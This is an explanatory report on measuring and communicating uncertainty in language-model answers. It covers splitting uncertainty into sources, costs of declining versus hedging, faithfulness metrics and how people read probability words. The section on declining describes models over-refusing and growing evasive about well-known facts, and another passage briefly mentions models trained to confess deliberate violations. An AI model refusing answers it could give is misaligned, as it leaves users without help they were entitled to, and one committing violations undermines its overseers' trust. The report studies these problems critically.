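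There are no correct labels to compare these diagnoses with, so Nan and colleagues clarified every question and measured how much the variation in answers fell. For Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA, entropy fell by 37% where the diagnosis was ambiguity and by 24% where it was a knowledge gap. A larger fall for ambiguity is as expected, but the difference is not large, and for GPT-3.5 on school science questions it almost disappeared (28% against 24%). Clarifying a question seems to reduce the variation in answers whatever the cause of the uncertainty.

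For knowledge gaps, the second model also names the missing fact, and a web search supplies a passage about it. On physics questions where GPT-4o had been very uncertain, this raised accuracy from 30% to 72%, but Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose only from 28% to 35%. The main comparison is with no search, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from naming the missing fact rather than from searching in general.

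Nan and colleagues inspected 40 of these physics and chemistry questions by hand and found that the model still got 23 wrong after receiving the passage. Most of those errors were mistakes in logic or long calculations. A model that confuses moles with concentration halfway through a calculation needs to redo it, preferably with a tool that checks the units. Asking a clarifying question or searching again won't help.

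### The same formula with opposite labels

Mathematically, all the methods that vary something and measure disagreement are one method. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, prove that the split holds for any variable in place of $\theta$, and for any measure under which a mixture of predictions is at least as uncertain as its parts are on average. The formula divides uncertainty into disagreement between variants and uncertainty within them. It does not determine which of the two is ignorance. That depends on what the researcher varied and why, and researchers have made different choices:

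| What varies | Disagreement between variants | Uncertainty within variants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | Epistemic | Aleatoric | The standard method |
| Clarifications of the question | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Hou and colleagues |
| Paraphrases of the question | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Cox and colleagues |
| Paraphrases of the question | "Input ambiguity" | Not part of the measure | Taparia and colleagues |

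The second and third rows can both be right, since a clarification changes the meaning and a paraphrase shouldn't. The last two rows conflict because they give the same measurement different labels, which lead to different actions. Taparia and colleagues recommend asking the user for clarification when paraphrases produce different answers. But one of their examples, "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?", is a clear question with an "input ambiguity" of 0.72. The model is unsure of the answer, and its answers change with the wording, as Cox and colleagues would predict. A user asked to clarify the question would have nothing to add, so the system should look up the answer instead.

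Other papers use the terms even more loosely. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) classifies an error as epistemic if the model asserted it confidently and as aleatoric if the model hedged. By that rule, "I don't have enough information" is a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, although textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the kind caused by missing information. A builder has to check what a method's authors varied before relying on a claim that it "measures epistemic uncertainty".

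### Whether the distinction makes sense at all

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the definitions contradict each other even in toy examples and become meaningless in a conversation, which is a more fundamental problem than careless labelling.

Their toy example is in effect the trick coin. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, the trick coin has the maximum, because one possibility makes heads certain and the other makes tails certain. Some researchers instead measure epistemic uncertainty by how many possibilities remain. By that measure, the trick coin has almost none, since only two possibilities are left, and the bent coin has the maximum. Others measure how far a question lies from the training data, and they would need to know what other coins the forecaster had seen.

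Authors also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Some authors call the resulting errors aleatoric because no amount of data removes them. Others point out that a curved model would remove them. A builder who accepts the first usage may give up on errors that a better model could fix.

The estimates are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments on image classifiers in which the aleatoric and epistemic scores had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The two scores also did about equally well on tasks meant for only one of them. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that the estimators may be at fault rather than the concepts, but someone building a system has only the estimators to work with.

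For an assistant, the most important objection is that conversation can change which kind of uncertainty a question seems to have. "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. Training can't tell a model where the user lives, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric (irreducible). But the assistant can remove it by asking, so it also looks epistemic (reducible). If the user doesn't answer, it looks aleatoric again. The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen concluded in 2009 that the labels only reflect which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

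The dispute over the trick coin is easier to settle than Kirchhof and colleagues suggest, at least for someone deciding whether to gather more evidence. Disagreement, unlike the number of remaining possibilities, ranks the three coins in the same order as the value of a practice toss. The objection about conversations is stronger, because calling uncertainty "reducible" is incomplete until someone specifies who could reduce it and how. Kirchhof and colleagues still keep the terms for some purposes, such as choosing which training data to collect, provided that authors define them. For conversations, they propose that assistants ask follow-up questions, then describe the competing possibilities and what would settle the matter.

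### Replacing two sources with three or four

Taparia and colleagues respond to this critique by replacing the two labels with three sources of uncertainty: input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness (the variation from picking words at random). They measure ambiguity by changing the wording, knowledge gaps by changing the adapter, and decoding randomness by changing the random seed, holding the other two fixed each time. The remedy for ambiguity is to clarify the question, for knowledge gaps to retrieve information, and for decoding randomness to change the sampling settings. Ou and colleagues propose a similar list of four sources: the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding process.

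These lists show more clearly where variation enters the system, but they don't yet give a reliable diagnosis. Taparia and colleagues' three scores don't add up to a total, because an ambiguous question also makes sampled answers vary more. The knowledge score performed at chance on trivia, and the ambiguity score rises for clear questions such as the one about the musical. None of the three predicted errors well on school mathematics problems, where the best AUROC was 0.598.

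Decoding randomness is also doubtful as a separate source of uncertainty. When asked who voiced Gomez in the Addams Family cartoons, Gemma 3 27B correctly names John Astin if it always picks the most likely word, and sometimes names Ted Cassidy if it samples. Turning sampling off gives the right answer here, but it also hides from the user that the model put some probability on Ted Cassidy. Sampling agreement methods use variation between samples to detect errors, so a builder should measure that variation before suppressing it.

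The scores work better as warnings. On trivia, 17% of answers were wrong when the paraphrase score and the sampling score were both low, and 83% were wrong when both were high.

### What survives for practice

It is useful to separate ambiguity from other causes of uncertainty, because a model may know every relevant fact and still give several valid answers, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out. A score that treats this variation as doubt will flag good answers. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), on medical questions, cites evidence that methods with a single total uncertainty score perform much worse on ambiguous questions. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding information about whether a question was ambiguous improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure tested, though the method needs training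 questions that people have already labelled.

Below that level, numerically splitting a language model's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts is too unreliable to use for choosing an action. Like sampling, it also misses errors that the model repeats every time.

A system can find the cause more dependably by trying remedies, starting with those that take the least work, and seeing what changes. When a signal flags an answer, the system can first list the plausible readings of the question and check whether they lead to different answers. If they don't, it can search for sources and use them to answer again. The search also shows whether the fact exists yet. For example, no source can contain next June's interest rate decision, though sources may improve the forecast. Answers that vary less after one of these steps may still be wrong, so the builder should test the whole procedure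 on graded questions.

Disagreement among experts should be handled separately because the formula counts it as epistemic uncertainty, but more evidence may not reduce it. Suppose one expert gives a treatment a 90% chance of working and another gives it 10%. The average is 50% and the variance is again 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from the difference between the experts and 0.09 from the uncertainty within each forecast. One toss would settle the disagreement about the trick coin, but the experts may have read the same trials and may still disagree after the next one. An assistant that reports only "50%" hides both positions, and further searching may only find more people who hold each one.

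| Why the answer is uncertain | How to recognise it | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The question has several readings | Plausible readings lead to different answers | Ask what was meant, or answer each reading |
| The fact exists but the model lacks it | Answers to a clear question vary, or other models disagree | Look it up and cite the source |
| The reasoning went wrong | The same facts lead to different results | Redo the calculation with a tool |
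| The outcome is still open | It depends on an event that hasn't happened | Say that nobody can know yet, give a probability, and say when the answer will be known |
| Experts disagree | Good sources draw different conclusions from the same evidence | Report that experts disagree, with each position and what might settle it |

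## Deciding whether to answer plainly, hedge or decline

A system may still be unsure of an answer after asking the user what the question meant and looking up what it could. It can then state the answer plainly, hedge it, or decline to answer.

### What developers ask of their models

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about".

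Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company also uses to train its model Claude. The constitution treats calibration as part of honesty, as Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. *Model Integrity and Character* quotes the start of the entry on calibration: Claude "tries to have calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning".

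Calibration alone would be a weak requirement, since assistant A met it perfectly by stating 70% confidence in every answer. OpenAI's value, at least in that summary, is closer to what a user needs, because a model that is truthful about what it is uncertain about has to say which answers are doubtful.

In a passage on medical, legal and financial advice, an earlier edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave examples of both answering too plainly and declining too readily. When a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong, a bare diagnosis of orthostatic hypotension (a drop in blood pressure on standing) breaks the rules. The approved reply calls this the typical cause, lists what can bring it on, and says when to see a doctor. When another user asks whether to buy a certain stock, declining and offering only generalities also breaks the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI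 Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that the October 2026 edition differs little from its predecessor in philosophy and practice.

These passages describe good answers but don't specify how uncertain an answer has to be before a model should hedge or withhold it. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

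### What declining costs

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that models should often hedge where they now either assert or decline. They consider factual questions with one clear answer, put to a model that cannot search. They focus mainly on obscure facts, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*.

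They first claim that models have become more accurate on such questions mostly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at recognizing which facts they lack. As evidence, they plot 2025 results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most leading models answered nearly everything and made many errors. Models that declined more often made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, and no model combined few errors with many right answers. The plot is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, because it shows how models performed at one time, not how they improved.

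A calibrated model does not necessarily discriminate between right and wrong answers, as assistant A showed. A model that declines when unsure needs to do this, or it will withhold right answers along with the wrong ones. Yona and colleagues collect published AUROCs for factual questions and find that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. For example, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions.

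To show what such figures mean in practice, they simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. Right answers tended to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, but the scores overlapped enough that the AUROC was only 0.71. They then recalibrated the scores almost perfectly, so that miscalibration could not affect the result. The model still had to discard 52% of its right answers to cut wrong answers from 25% to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would discard about 28% of its right answers, and that share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

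The 25% and 5% error rates are shares of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 1,000 questions, the model starts with 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones. It ends with 360 right and 50 wrong, so 12% of the answers it still gives are wrong. A user who sees only those answers might well expect "5% errors" to mean that 5% of them are wrong. With the simulation's distributions, reaching that rate would mean discarding about 97% of the right answers.

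AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers are lost, though. Assistant B has an AUROC of 0.86. If it declined its 40 low-confidence answers, its wrong answers would fall from 30 per 100 questions to 3, and it would lose 13 of its 70 right answers, or 19%. The simulation, at about the same AUROC, cuts errors less and loses more right answers. B does better because it has a large group of answers that are nearly all right. Yona and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the whole curve of right answers against errors and comparing methods at the same error rate. Otherwise a developer can appear to have made a model more truthful just by making it decline more often. They also recommend testing for side effects, since a model that has learned to refuse obscure questions may become evasive about well-known facts too.

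The AUROC range comes largely from models of the GPT-4 generation. Meyer and colleagues tested two newer models on easy trivia, and both came close to the level at which declining loses almost nothing, though they made few errors. On the more obscure questions of SimpleQA, Hamidieh and colleagues' method reached only the bottom of the range for GPT-4o and fell below it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The premise therefore looks sound for obscure facts and doubtful for common ones, and builders should measure the loss on the questions their own systems get.

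### Matching the hedge to the model's own doubt

Suppose a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers. Declining to give any of them avoids 40 errors but withholds 60 right answers. Stating them all plainly gives the user 40 errors with no warning. Hedging each one gives the user all 60 right answers and a warning that any of the 100 could be wrong. Yona and colleagues therefore redefine a hallucination as a confident error, and treat a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis for the user to consider.

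A developer could abuse this definition by hedging everything, which would bring the hallucination rate to zero and tell users nothing. Yona and colleagues rule this out by asking for faithful uncertainty, which means that the stated uncertainty matches the model's intrinsic uncertainty for that particular answer. To measure the intrinsic side, an evaluator samples $k$ further answers to the same question and counts how many of them conflict with the claim $A$. If that number is $d$, the intrinsic confidence is:

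$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{d}{k}$$

The stated side is the claim's decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$. This is the probability that a reader would give to the claim from the wording alone, and in practice a second language model plays the reader. The faithfulness of a response with $n$ claims is one minus the average gap:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A}|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)|$$

For the minor bridge in Portugal, six of ten sampled answers were 1931, so the intrinsic confidence in 1931 is 0.6. If the model writes "It opened in 1931", a reader would take that as 100% certain, so $F$ is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. If it writes "It probably opened in 1931, but I'm not certain", and a reader takes that as 65%, $F$ is 0.95. If it writes "I really don't know, maybe 1931", and a reader takes that as 20%, $F$ is 0.6 again, so hedging too much lowers $F$ as much as hedging too little.

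A plain average of $F$ overrates models that are usually confident. Suppose a model has an intrinsic confidence of 1 in 90 answers and 0.2 in the other ten, and states all 100 without hedging. Its average is 0.92, even though it gave no warning on the ten answers that needed one. Yona and colleagues therefore group answers by intrinsic confidence and give each group the same weight, which produces a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that always sounds certain gets a cMFG of about 0.5.

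By the paper's formula, a model whose wording ignores its confidence can score above 0.5 on cMFG, although the paper describes 0.5 as the score of any such model. If a model phrased every claim as a fifty-fifty guess, the gap between its decisiveness and its confidence would average 0.25 over evenly spread confidence levels, and the model would score 0.75. Its hedges would be identical on every answer, so they wouldn't help users decide which answers to check. Anyone who selects or trains models on cMFG should also check that decisiveness rises with confidence, for instance with a rank correlation.

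### When the model is sure and wrong

Suppose again that the bridge opened in 1934 and all ten sampled answers are 1931. The model's intrinsic confidence is 1, so the most faithful reply is "1931" without a hedge, which gets a perfect score but misleads the user. Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes and expect that only improving the model's knowledge will remove them.

These mistakes can be common. On the hard science questions where Ding found that gpt-4.1's samples broadly agreed, a perfectly faithful gpt-4.1 would have answered with high confidence and been wrong nearly half the time.

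A faithful "I'm sure" means only that the model would give the same answer again, but the user wants to know whether the bridge opened in 1931. The model's intrinsic confidence shows how likely the answer is to be correct only if that confidence is also calibrated, as the example of the 60% answers assumed.

A builder with graded answers can do better than faithfully reporting the model's internal confidence. If near-unanimous answers to hard science questions were graded right about half the time, the system should give users that figure. This would lower its faithfulness score, because a stated confidence of about 50% doesn't match the model's internal near-certainty, but users would be better informed. Where graded answers exist, the hedge should follow the recalibrated confidence. Where they don't, intrinsic uncertainty is a reasonable substitute and much better than using the same tone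 for every answer.

### Objections to hedging

Users may prefer decisive answers, and constant hedging can come across as incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that they aren't asking for hedges in creative work, and that a hedge in a long answer can apply to one date or one line of code without getting in the way. This answers the complaint that hedges clutter answers, but only experiments with users can show whether people would choose an assistant that hedges over one that sounds sure.

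Other researchers think the discrimination gap may be temporary. They argue that models already encode which statements are true, and that better probes will eventually detect this. Yona and colleagues are sceptical, because this would require one representation of truth that covers every obscure fact, and existing probes generalise poorly to new kinds of question. They also point to an experiment in which researchers trained models to confess their own violations. The models learned to confess deliberate violations, but this did not carry over to factual errors, as one would expect if the models had no internal sign of those errors. Systems can use confidence signals now, without waiting for better probes.

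The two sides disagree more about where research effort should go than about what a builder should do. A better probe would move more answers into the groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so the system would hedge less often. It might also catch some errors that the model repeats every time, which hedges based on sampling always miss. But unless the probe can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, some answers will still fall in the middle, and the builder will face the same choice about those. Yona and colleagues respond similarly to the worry that hedging distracts from making models more knowledgeable. They want both, with hedges for whatever the model still doesn't know.

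### Whether models can describe their own doubt

Yona and colleagues argue that faithful uncertainty is achievable in principle because everything it requires is inside the model. If a model's confidence in the answer 1931 is 0.6, it only has to detect that confidence and put it into words, whether or not 1931 is right. Current models mostly fail to do this. Yona and colleagues report typical cMFG scores of 0.5 to 0.7, below what the uniform fifty-fifty guesser would get.

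*SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, in which a model has to summarise all the answers it considers possible and how likely each one is, instead of giving one answer with a hedge. For the bridge, a good summary would be "It most likely opened in 1931, possibly in 1934, and less likely in 1928." The paper's metric measures the distance between such a summary and the distribution of the model's sampled answers. In studies with people and with deliberately altered summaries, it detected even slight deviations.

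All the modern models tested failed this test. Neither reasoning before answering nor fine-tuning for the task helped. But when the researchers sampled several answers and put them into the prompt, the models summarized them faithfully. So the models could describe conflicting answers they were shown, but could not work out beforehand what those answers would be.

This suggests that a builder shouldn't wait for models that can introspect. The system can sample ten answers, show them to the model, and ask for a summary, though this requires extra sampling. The finding doesn't refute the feasibility argument, which is about what training could achieve, and other work on fine-tuning for faithful wording has had more encouraging results.

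A model might also use hedges consistently but in its own way. If one model always used "perhaps" when it was 80% confident, a builder could learn what its hedges mean and translate them. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They told each model to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when uncertain. They then used a second model to extract the phrases, and measured the first model's intrinsic confidence in each sentence by repeated sampling. They defined a phrase's meaning, for each model and dataset, as the average confidence of the sentences containing it, and treated the absence of a hedge as a phrase of its own.

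The meanings stayed fairly consistent on new questions from the same dataset, where the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16. On other datasets the error was larger for every model. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a phrase that meant 80% confidence on one task could easily mean 54% on another. For most models, the same phrase also meant clearly higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate.

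The phrases also had similar meanings. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of the confidence levels they stood for was only 8% to 29% of the average, depending on the model. If the average were 80% confidence, the standard deviation would be about 6 to 23 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the narrowest spread and also the smallest errors on other datasets. Those small errors are less impressive because phrases that all mean nearly the same thing are easy to predict.

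Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one dataset to another, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan excluded sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it barely changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B. A hedge from these models is some evidence of doubt, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" is little evidence of how much. It is safer for the system to measure confidence separately and base the wording on that.

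### A rule from three costs

With a recalibrated confidence $p$ for an answer, the choice comes down to three costs. Let $W$ be the cost of acting on a wrong answer, $M$ the cost of ending up without an answer, and $C$ the cost to the user of checking one. Assume for now that a user who sees a hedge always checks, and that the check always catches an error. The expected costs are:

| Response | Expected cost |
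|---|---|
| Answer plainly | $(1-p)W$ |
| Hedge | $C + (1-p)M$ |
| Decline | $M$ |

The hedge costs one check every time, and if the answer turns out to be wrong, the user is left without one. Comparing the first two rows, a plain answer beats a hedge when $(1-p)(W-M) < C$. Comparing the last two, a hedge beats declining when $C < pM$. When a wrong answer is worse than none, and a check is cheap enough to be worth considering, the rule is therefore:

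$$\text{hedge if} \quad \frac{C}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{C}{W-M}$$

Above that range the system should answer plainly, and below it the system should decline.

Suppose someone writing a travel guide needs the year the bridge opened. A wrong year in print takes an hour to correct, so $W$ is 60 minutes. Without an answer, the writer has to spend 20 minutes in archives, so $M$ is 20. Checking a particular year takes 4 minutes, because confirming a date is quicker than finding one. The system should decline below 4/20 = 20% confidence, answer plainly above 1 − 4/40 = 90%, and hedge in between. At 60% confidence, the writer loses an average of 24 minutes with a plain answer, 12 with a hedge and 20 if the system declines.

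If a check takes longer than $M(W-M)/W$, here 13.3 minutes, hedging is never the best choice. The system should then answer plainly when $p$ exceeds $1 - M/W$, here 67%, and otherwise decline. If a wrong answer is no worse than none, as when someone is brainstorming titles, a plain answer is always best. This fits Yona and colleagues' decision to leave creative work out of their argument.

The costs in minutes for the two assistants, if all 100 of their questions were like this one, show what the hedge adds:

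| Options the system has | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer plainly | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Answer plainly or decline | 1,800 | 980 |
| Answer plainly, hedge or decline | 1,000 | 880 |

B answers its 60 high-confidence questions plainly and gets 3 wrong, which loses users 180 minutes. If it can't hedge, it declines the other 40, and users lose another 800 minutes. If it can hedge, users spend 160 minutes checking those 40 answers and lose 540 to the 27 errors they find. A gives every answer the same 70% confidence, so it hedges them all. This still saves a lot of time here because checks are quick. But A's users have to make 100 checks, compared with 40 for B's users, and people who see the same warning on every answer may stop checking.

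The rule changes if users stop checking hedged answers. Suppose half of them check and the other half act on the answer as if it had no hedge. The average time lost after a hedge is then $2 + 40(1-p)$ minutes, which is less than the 20 minutes lost after declining only when $p$ is above 55%. The system should therefore decline when $p$ is between 20% and 55%, where it would have hedged if users always checked.

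The rule also depends on good values of $p$. The system in the recalibration example never stated less than 90% confidence, so at face value all its answers meet the threshold for a plain answer (at exactly 90%, a plain answer and a hedge lose the same expected time). The 75 errors in its 200 answers would lose 4,500 minutes. With the recalibrated figures, which run from 30% to 85%, the system would hedge every answer and lose 2,300 minutes.

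A system that can search should consider doing so before it hedges, because it can usually check an answer faster than the user can. If a search adds half a minute of waiting and always finds the right year, it is worth doing whenever $(1-p) \times 60$ is more than 0.5, or at any confidence below about 99%. For a question with less at stake, the threshold would be lower. Yona and colleagues argue that a model with search tools still needs awareness of its own uncertainty. Without it, the model searches when it could already answer correctly, fails to search when it couldn't, and has no basis for weighing a poor source against its own knowledge. Real searches also return wrong or conflicting pages, so the system has to estimate $p$ again after searching and reapply the rule.

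Neither the system nor the user can check a prediction about an undecided outcome, such as next June's interest rate decision. A probability still lets someone choosing a mortgage prepare for different outcomes, so it is more useful than a flat prediction or a refusal.

The system rarely knows the three costs, because they depend on the user's situation. One user might put the year given for a bridge in a guidebook, where an error would waste an hour, while another might use it to settle a bet over a drink. A builder can set default thresholds for typical users and stricter ones for subjects such as medicine. For a drug dose, where a wrong answer could be thousands of times worse than having to check, almost no answer would be certain enough to give plainly. But any fixed threshold will be wrong for some users, and they can apply their own only if the system shows its confidence in a form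 they understand.

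## Choosing words, numbers and placement

Suppose a system is 95% confident in one answer and 30% confident in another. It needs to word the two answers so that the user can see that the second is much less certain.

### How people read probability words

The same word can mean very different things to different people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The meaning also depends on the subject. People take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than to insomnia, even if the two are equally common. An assistant that calls every side effect of a drug "possible" may therefore convey a different probability for each one.

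The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, tries to avoid this by defining its terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether the definitions work. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the panel meant. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open the table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

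| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading without numbers in the text | Median reading with a range in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

By the panel's definitions, "very likely" and "very unlikely" are at least 80 percentage points apart. The volunteers' median readings were 53 points apart when the text had no numbers and 73 points apart when it included ranges. Individual readings varied a lot, and a quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, though double negatives may explain some of the confusion about the negative terms. One sentence, for example, called it very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent.

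A later study with samples from 24 countries gave similar results. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most participants read "very likely" as around 70%. For the most extreme terms, adding numbers doubled the share of readings that matched the definitions.

The numbers have to be in the sentence itself. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (*Verbal probabilities*, 2019) gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and measured how much the range each reader took a probability phrase to mean overlapped with the official range. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for words alone and 66% when the official range followed the phrase in brackets. It was 40% when readers had to hover over the phrase to see the range, and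 39% when they had to open a table. About half of the readers in those two groups never looked up the ranges.

Readers also disagreed more about negative terms than about positive ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". "It probably opened in 1931" is therefore safer than "it is unlikely to have opened in any other year".

Even official definitions of "likely" differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, it means a probability of 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. In the US intelligence standard that Wintle and colleagues used, it means 55–80%. If an AI system uses "likely" without a number, the user has to guess which range applies.

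### Confidence expressions in seven languages

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, studied the hedges that language models produce. They had GPT-5 mini write answers with different degrees of certainty in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin. Native speakers then read 80 answers in their language and rated how confident the AI seemed in each by giving a lowest and highest probability. The dataset covers 560 expressions and about 5,000 judgements.

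The average reader's interval was between 22 and 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. For 11% of the expressions, readers fell into separate groups whose intervals did not overlap. In most of the English cases, only one reader differed from the rest, but "I guess d" was among the few expressions that split readers more evenly. In Japanese, 25% of the expressions produced separate groups. Some of these were double hedges, which one group read as almost no confidence and another as low to moderate confidence. Terranova and colleagues therefore represent each expression with a probability distribution instead of a single number.

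The probabilities people assigned to these expressions also varied by language. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain expressions higher probabilities than most other groups did, while Japanese speakers gave the most certain ones lower probabilities. A developer who translates a list of English hedges word for word may therefore change how confident the system sounds.

The evidence for differences between languages is limited. GPT-5 mini wrote separate phrases for each language, so the differences could come from the phrases rather than the readers, and only seven to ten people read each set. Terranova and colleagues may also slightly understate the disagreement among readers of the same language, because they excluded six of the 70 readers for giving unexpected answers to check questions.

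Giving each hedge a single number can make people seem to agree more than they do about what it means. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) built an English dataset by averaging people's scores for each phrase, after discarding every score outside a band around the average for its level of certainty. This left 12,762 of 50,000 scores. The averages may be useful for converting hedges into numbers, but they show little about how much a typical group of users would disagree.

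### Percentages, ranges and comparisons

Percentages avoid the ambiguity of words, and often separate right answers from wrong ones better than a model's hedges. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to hedge if it was uncertain, its hedges separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.67 on two sets of questions, compared with 0.74 and 0.79 for its stated percentages. On a third set, both had an AUROC of 0.81. Terranova and colleagues found that hedges were better calibrated than percentages in small open models, but recalibration can correct the percentages.

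A percentage should be no more precise than the estimate behind it. Ulmer and colleagues explain that people treat multiples of five as round figures but take a number like 52 as exact. The recalibrated 30% in the earlier example had a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so "about 30%" describes it well, while "31.4%" would be too precise.

Percentages near 100% can make a large difference look small. Answers with 95% confidence are wrong five times as often as answers with 99% confidence, if both figures are calibrated. "Wrong about 1 time in 20" and "wrong about 1 time in 100" make the difference easier to see. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) suggest giving both sides of a probability, because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving.

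The width of a probability range can show how firm an estimate is. Budescu and colleagues recommend changing the width to suit the evidence, so that one finding might be "likely (66–85%)" and another "likely (80–90%)". When the text gave narrower ranges, readers' own intervals for "very likely" shrank from 23 points to 11. An AI system should use such ranges sparingly, because a numerical forecast already has a range for the quantity itself, and a user who sees "sales of 40 to 60 units (80–90%)" has to keep the two apart.

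A direct comparison tells the reader which answers are less certain, as in "The first two figures come from the published accounts, but the third is little more than a guess." The reader doesn't have to infer the difference from separate labels, a task many people get wrong. In the experiment by Budescu and colleagues, 64% of readers who saw no numbers in the text put at least some of the probability terms in the wrong order, as did 50% of readers who saw numerical ranges.

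A comparison is also easier for the system, which only has to rank the answers correctly. But the third figure can be much less reliable than the first two even if those are unreliable themselves, so the user still needs to know how reliable the best figures are. These experiments tested words and ranges rather than comparisons, so the support for comparisons comes more from reasoning than from direct evidence.

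### Keeping probability apart from strength of evidence

The IPCC uses one scale for how likely something is and another for how well the evidence supports a finding. The second, which it calls "confidence", runs from "very low" to "very high" and combines the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence with how far it agrees. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability, so "strength of evidence" is a clearer name. Similarly, under ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive that sets their standards, US intelligence analysts are expected to state both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgement.

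The second scale adds information when two equal probabilities call for different decisions, as with the fair coin and the trick coin. Suppose an assistant gives each of two treatments a 60% chance of working, one based on ten large trials and the other on one small trial. A patient who could wait a month for a new trial has much more reason to wait in the second case. The IPCC guidance makes the same distinction when it tells authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

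A patient told only that an answer has "low confidence" can't tell whether waiting for new evidence would help. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, distinguish three things the phrase can mean: that the available evidence is unreliable, that reasonable people hold a wide range of opinions, or that new information could change the estimate a lot. In their experiments, each of these affected national security professionals' views of high-stakes decisions differently, and inexperienced forecasters could tell the three apart. An assistant should therefore say which meaning applies, for example by writing "A trial due next month could change this figure a lot" instead of "low confidence."

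Two certainty labels in one sentence can confuse readers. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes a US climate report that calls an increase in extreme heat "virtually certain" and then adds "high confidence". "Virtually certain" is the top of one scale and "high confidence" is the second-highest level of another, so a reader may wonder how sure the authors are.

The IPCC guidance reduces this problem by telling authors to give only one of the two scales in most cases. They may state a probability alone if the strength of evidence is high or very high. Even so, *Confident, likely, or both* reports criticism that authors applied the rules inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remained unclear. According to the National Intelligence University, intelligence analysts also applied confidence levels inconsistently and were unclear about how they differed from likelihood, because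 the 2007 version of the directive did not define the levels.

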